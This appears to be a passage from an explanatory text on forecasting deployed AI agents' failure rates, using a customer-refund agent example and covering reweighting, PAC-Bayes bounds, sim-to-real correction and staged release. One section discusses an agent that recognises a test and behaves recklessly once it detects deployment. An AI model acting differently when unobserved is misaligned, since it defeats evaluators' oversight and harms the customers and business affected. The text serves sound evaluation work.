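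In *MANDOLINE*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) developed a general version for classifiers, such as programs that label a review as positive or negative. Users write short rules that sort examples by the features they expect to change. The method then compares how common those features are in the scored test data and in unscored data from deployment. When the rules captured the whole change, the method's forecast error was as little as a third of that of standard weighting methods.

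Sorting by a few relevant features also lets the shop match next month's chats to the test. Every order number in those chats will be new, so a program that compared complete conversations would find no overlap. The shop can ignore order numbers as long as they don't affect how well the agent does.

Reweighting magnifies chance errors when it gives a small stratum more weight. If the shop tested 10,000 conversations in the old proportions, only 100 were manipulative, and reweighting roughly triples the standard error, from 0.05 to 0.16 percentage points. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in tables of personal data and proposes training a generative model on the test data to produce more examples of the rare groups. The shop can reduce the standard error more directly, to 0.06 points, by running 900 more manipulative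 conversations.

Running more test episodes doesn't help if the agent's behavior within a stratum changes. Suppose the extra manipulative requests all use a new forged email that someone posted online, and it works 40% of the time. The real failure rate is then 1.9%, nearly three times the forecast. Reweighting also doesn't help with a kind of request that the test left out, because there is no measured failure rate to reweight.

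### Guarantees for a sample and for a shift

Two simple inequalities limit how wrong a forecast can be, each under its own conditions. Hoeffding's inequality covers sampling error. If the evaluator draws n environments independently and every score lies between 0 and 1, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

above the observed one. For 500 environments this is 0.055, or about 5.5 percentage points. The same margin applies in the other direction, but an evaluator who wants both limits at once needs 6.1 points.

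The inequality holds for any pattern of scores, so it can be used when environments give partial credit. When each environment is scored only as a pass or a failure, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a much tighter bound. With no failures in 500 environments, it puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6%.

The conditions are easy to violate. Five hundred episodes in 50 environments count as only 50 independent draws, which widens the margin to 17 points. The developers must also choose the agent before the test. If they try 20 prompts on the same 500 environments and release the best one, they need a 7.7-point margin to cover all 20. Like any estimate of generalized accuracy, the result applies only to the distribution that the environments came from.

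To cover a different deployment distribution D′, the evaluator can use the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σ |D′(e) − D(e)|, summed over all environments e

The total variation distance d between the test and deployment distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In the worst case, all of it moves from an environment where the agent always passes to one where it always fails, so the expected score can change by up to d.

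In the shop's new mix, 4 percentage points have moved from routine to manipulative requests, so the failure rate can rise from 0.28% to at most 4.28%. This limit is loose, but it holds even if all the extra manipulative requests use the new forged email, which made the reweighted forecast wrong.

The weak point is d, which the evaluator has to estimate from traffic records or assume. Comparing the shares of each kind of request gives only a lower bound on d, because the requests within each kind may also have changed.

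### A guarantee for agents trained on the sample

Training usually compares far more than 20 versions of an agent. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, derived a guarantee for robots that learn from the same environments that support the guarantee. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The designer first assigns probabilities to the possible control rules, before seeing any environments. Training shifts probability toward the rules that work well, and the robot draws its rule at random from the result. With probability 1 − δ,

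true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of training environments, and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far training has moved the probabilities from their starting values. The guarantee is therefore weaker when training fits the robot closely to its environments by moving these probabilities a long way.

With 500 environments and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes bound adds 8.2 points even if training changes nothing, compared with 5.5 for a finished agent tested on fresh environments. A team that can set aside 500 fresh environments will often do better to use them for a test. The PAC-Bayes bound is most useful when environments are too scarce to hold any back.

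In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to steer between 20 to 40 cylinders using a distance sensor. It had 50 possible steering rules. These are the guarantees at 99% confidence, next to the success rates that the researchers estimated from 100,000 new environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
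| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The extra environments hardly improved the robot. They mainly let the researchers prove more about it.

These guarantees cover new environments from the training distribution. The robust version covers every deployment distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution stays within a chosen limit. Majumdar and colleagues trained the robot among obstacles that tended to be small, then tested it among larger ones. With 5,000 training environments, they could guarantee 80.3% success for any distribution within the limit, about 13 points lower than the ordinary guarantee of 93.0% for obstacles like those in training. The estimated success rate among the larger obstacles was 91.8%.

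The change in the shop's mix has a KL divergence of 0.041, half the limit in that experiment. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails 0.28% of the time on the old mix can fail at most 2.9% of the time on the new one, a tighter limit than the 4.28% from total variation. But the KL divergence is infinite if deployment includes anything the test distribution can't produce. If the test could never have produced the new forged email, the robust guarantee no longer applies, though the total variation limit still does.

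Even an inaccurate generator of environments can contribute to a guarantee about performance in new environments. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Agarwal, Veer and colleagues, 2021) used a generator of hollow cylinders to set the starting probabilities over policies for a robot that grasps mugs, then trained on a small set of realistic mugs. A poor generator weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it, because the bound is calculated from results on the realistic mugs.

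Majumdar and colleagues also trained a drone in simulation, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and then flew it around real obstacles. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. That result fits the guarantee, but it is also compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. The theorem doesn't cover the step from simulated to real flight.

### Correcting a simulation with a small real sample

A few real episodes can correct a large simulated test. Suppose the shop runs 5,000 episodes with simulated customers, and the agent resolves 80% of the requests. The shop picks 200 of those episodes at random and has people play the same customers. On these 200, the agent succeeds 79% of the time in simulation and 72% of the time with people. The simulation is 7 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is

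80% + (72% − 79%) = 73%

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased for the test distribution even if the simulation is poor, as long as the evaluator chooses the real episodes at random. Choosing the 200 easiest customers to act out would bias the estimate.

The correction removes a constant bias of any size, but its precision depends on how often the simulated and real results agree in the same environment. If 15% of these pairs of results disagree, the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 from the 200 real episodes alone. Running about 74 more real episodes would improve precision by the same amount. If more than about 21% of the pairs disagree, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the real episodes alone. If the simulated results were unrelated to the real ones, 37% of the pairs would disagree.

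Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this with a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. They then added simulated objects from a public collection, more than 2,000 in the largest tests. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit, for example when the arm grasps an object but fails to place it. Each test used 60 pairs:

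| Test | Correlation of paired scores | Average real score | Average simulated score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on a tomato | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Over 25% |
| General model, four object positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Over 20% |
| General model, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | None |

With the hardest position excluded, the real robot nearly always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulation to predict. The shop would have the same problem with rare failures, since 200 real conversations would probably contain none.

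The added objects came from a different collection, which may have affected the estimates. In the test with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects but 0.77 on the added ones. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real average was 0.83. The added objects may have scored lower by chance, or they may be harder, in which case the estimate applies to a different set of objects. The shop avoids this problem by drawing its 200 real episodes from the 5,000 simulated ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for delicate robot tasks, likewise draws all its environments from one distribution and picks the real trials from them at random.

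### Simulated and real success rates in robotics

In robotics, researchers can compare simulated and real results directly by running the same control model on a physical robot and in a simulated copy of the scene. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that simulations ranked models in much the same order as physical tests, but that simulated success rates were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than real ones.

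In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video generator predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each movement. Checked against more than 1,600 real trials, it ranked eight versions of a control model accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, although simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points below real success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated scores were slightly higher than real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) found simulated rates close to the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91.

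Simulated and real results can have a correlation near 1 and still differ by a constant amount, so a simulator can be good for choosing between models but still need correction before anyone uses it to forecast a rate. Some of these correlations are also based on few models; *DREAM* compared only three on each task.

Agreement also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general tasks, but 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. A robot can also behave differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. On one task in the study, the robot succeeded 80% of the time in simulation and 100% in reality, but it succeeded in different ways.

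How well simulated results match real ones also depends on the simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, on nine tasks in three simulators and on real robots. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for the three simulators. Each real success rate came from only about 45 attempts, with a standard error of up to 7 points, so the real ranking is uncertain.

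SIMPLER had the lowest correlation of the simulators, although it had done well with earlier models. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports that SIMPLER's results don't correlate strongly with real-world results for recent general-purpose models. Evaluators should therefore repeat the comparison with real robots when the models change.

Safety results can disagree even when success rates agree. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, ran three models in matched simulated and real scenes and recorded both whether the robot finished and whether it broke a safety rule, for example by knocking something over. Across 12 comparisons, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for safety violations. These are the violations in 30 attempts after the researchers moved the objects or changed the target's appearance:

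| Model | Cluttered scene, simulated | Cluttered scene, real | Drawer, simulated | Drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0 | 17 | 4 | 19 |
| π0 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

In the cluttered scene, the simulation produced no safety violations in 90 attempts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.3% on the violation rate. The real robots broke a safety rule in 53 of 90 attempts, or 59%. With the drawer, the simulation ranked the models in the opposite order from the real robots.

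Some of this gap may come from how it was measured, because the scenes matched only approximately, and a person judged the real attempts while a program judged the simulated ones. Even so, an evaluator who has validated a simulator on success rates shouldn't assume its safety results are valid too.

### Situations the test can never produce

However large the sample, test results cannot rule out any behavior in situations the test never produces. For example, a careful refund agent and a reckless one could act identically in every environment the test can produce. Real chats sometimes contain a live payment reference, which the test system never issues. When the reckless agent sees one, it pays whatever the customer asks, while the careful agent follows the policy. Any given test result is as likely with one agent as with the other, whether the evaluator runs 500 episodes or 5 billion. If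 30% of real chats contain such a reference, the agents' failure rates in deployment could differ by 30 percentage points.

Statistical corrections can't recover the missing information. Reweighting divides by each situation's probability in the test, which is zero here. Chen and colleagues call this support shift and point out that the weighted average no longer equals the average in deployment. As with the new forged email, only the limit from total variation still applies. But if every real chat contains some sign of deployment that no test contains, d is 1 and the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

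Evaluators usually assume that the difference is irrelevant, as the shop did with its order numbers. That assumption needs separate evidence if the agent can recognize a test. The agent could infer that it is no longer in one from a date after the launch or a payment that actually goes through. Good test scores can't rule out that it will then act differently, though it may not.

The evaluator can give some of these situations a positive probability in testing. The test system could issue payment references in the live format, and replaying real conversations brings in details that nobody thought to imitate. The shop can also hide signs of deployment from the agent, such as the date, if the agent doesn't need them. It should keep its limits on the agent's tools in case it overlooks some signs.

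### Releasing in stages

A staged release samples from deployment itself while limiting the damage. The shop might plan it like this:

| Stage | Conversations | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | The agent drafts replies in all chats | Staff write and send the real replies |
| First release | 1%, or 20 a day | Refunds of $100 at most, and staff check every one |
| Wider release | 10%, or 200 a day | Refunds of $100 at most, and staff check a sample |
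| Full release | 100%, or 2,000 a day | Staff approve refunds over $100 and check a sample |

Shadow use is safe, but it can't test complete conversations because customers respond to the staff's replies and not to the agent's. The first release can, but it takes 15 days without a failure to collect 300 conversations and bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1%.

Two weeks of the wider release add 2,800 conversations. At the forecast rate of 0.28%, about 8 should contain a failure, compared with about 19 at a rate of 0.68%. The shop could decide in advance to pause the release if the count reaches 14. That rule has about a 3% chance of pausing the release if the forecast is right and about a 90% chance if the rate is 0.68%. It works only if staff review all 2,800 conversations. If they read only a sample, the shop has to wait longer or accept a less sensitive rule.

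The shop should choose customers for each stage at random. Volunteers may be more patient than other customers, and a stage that includes only volunteers has the wrong mix of customers. Even a random 10% of customers may include few fraudsters, because fraudsters may not have discovered the agent yet.

Each safeguard also reduces the probability of some situation to zero. While the payment tool rejects refunds over $100, the shop learns nothing about how the agent handles larger ones. The agent can propose these refunds for the first time at full release, so staff should review them as closely as they reviewed small refunds in the first release.

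After full release, the shop should keep reading a random sample of conversations. Complaints will miss some failures, because a customer who received a forbidden refund won't complain. The readers should use the same definition of failure as the test and sort the conversations into the same strata.

Reweighting the test results can help show why a forecast was wrong. Suppose the shop forecast 0.28% but measures 0.90%, and manipulative requests now make up 5% of traffic. Reweighting the test results to the new mix gives 0.68%, so the change in mix accounts for 0.40 percentage points of the error. The other 0.22 points come from changes within the strata, a flaw in the test, or chance.

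### What a report should state

Other people can check a forecast only if the report contains enough detail to repeat the measurement. It should state:

- the version of the model, its harness, tools and settings, and the date of the test;
- the users, rules and period that the forecast covers, and whether the failure rate counts messages, conversations or something else;
- the strata and their shares, where each share came from, and what the test left out;
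- the number of distinct environments, the number of episodes in each, and the rule for excluding any;
- the definition of failure, who or what scored the episodes, and how often that scoring was wrong in a check by hand;
- the failure rate and confidence interval for each stratum, so that readers can reweight them;
- any changes during the episodes and their schedule, and any adversary's knowledge, powers and number of attempts;
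- which users, tools and settings were simulated, and how the results compared with real ones;
- any known signs that could tell the agent whether it was in a test, and whether changing them changed its behavior;
- the forecast itself, the date on which the evaluator recorded it, and the later result that would count as a miss.

The range used to decide whether a forecast missed has to allow for chance in both the test and the later check. If the shop tests 10,000 random conversations and later checks another 10,000, the 0.28% forecast has a 95% range of about 0.13% to 0.43%. A report could therefore commit staff to checking 10,000 random refund conversations from October to December and counting a failure rate outside that range as a miss. If the mix of requests has changed by then, the report should give both the forecast's original error and its error after reweighting.
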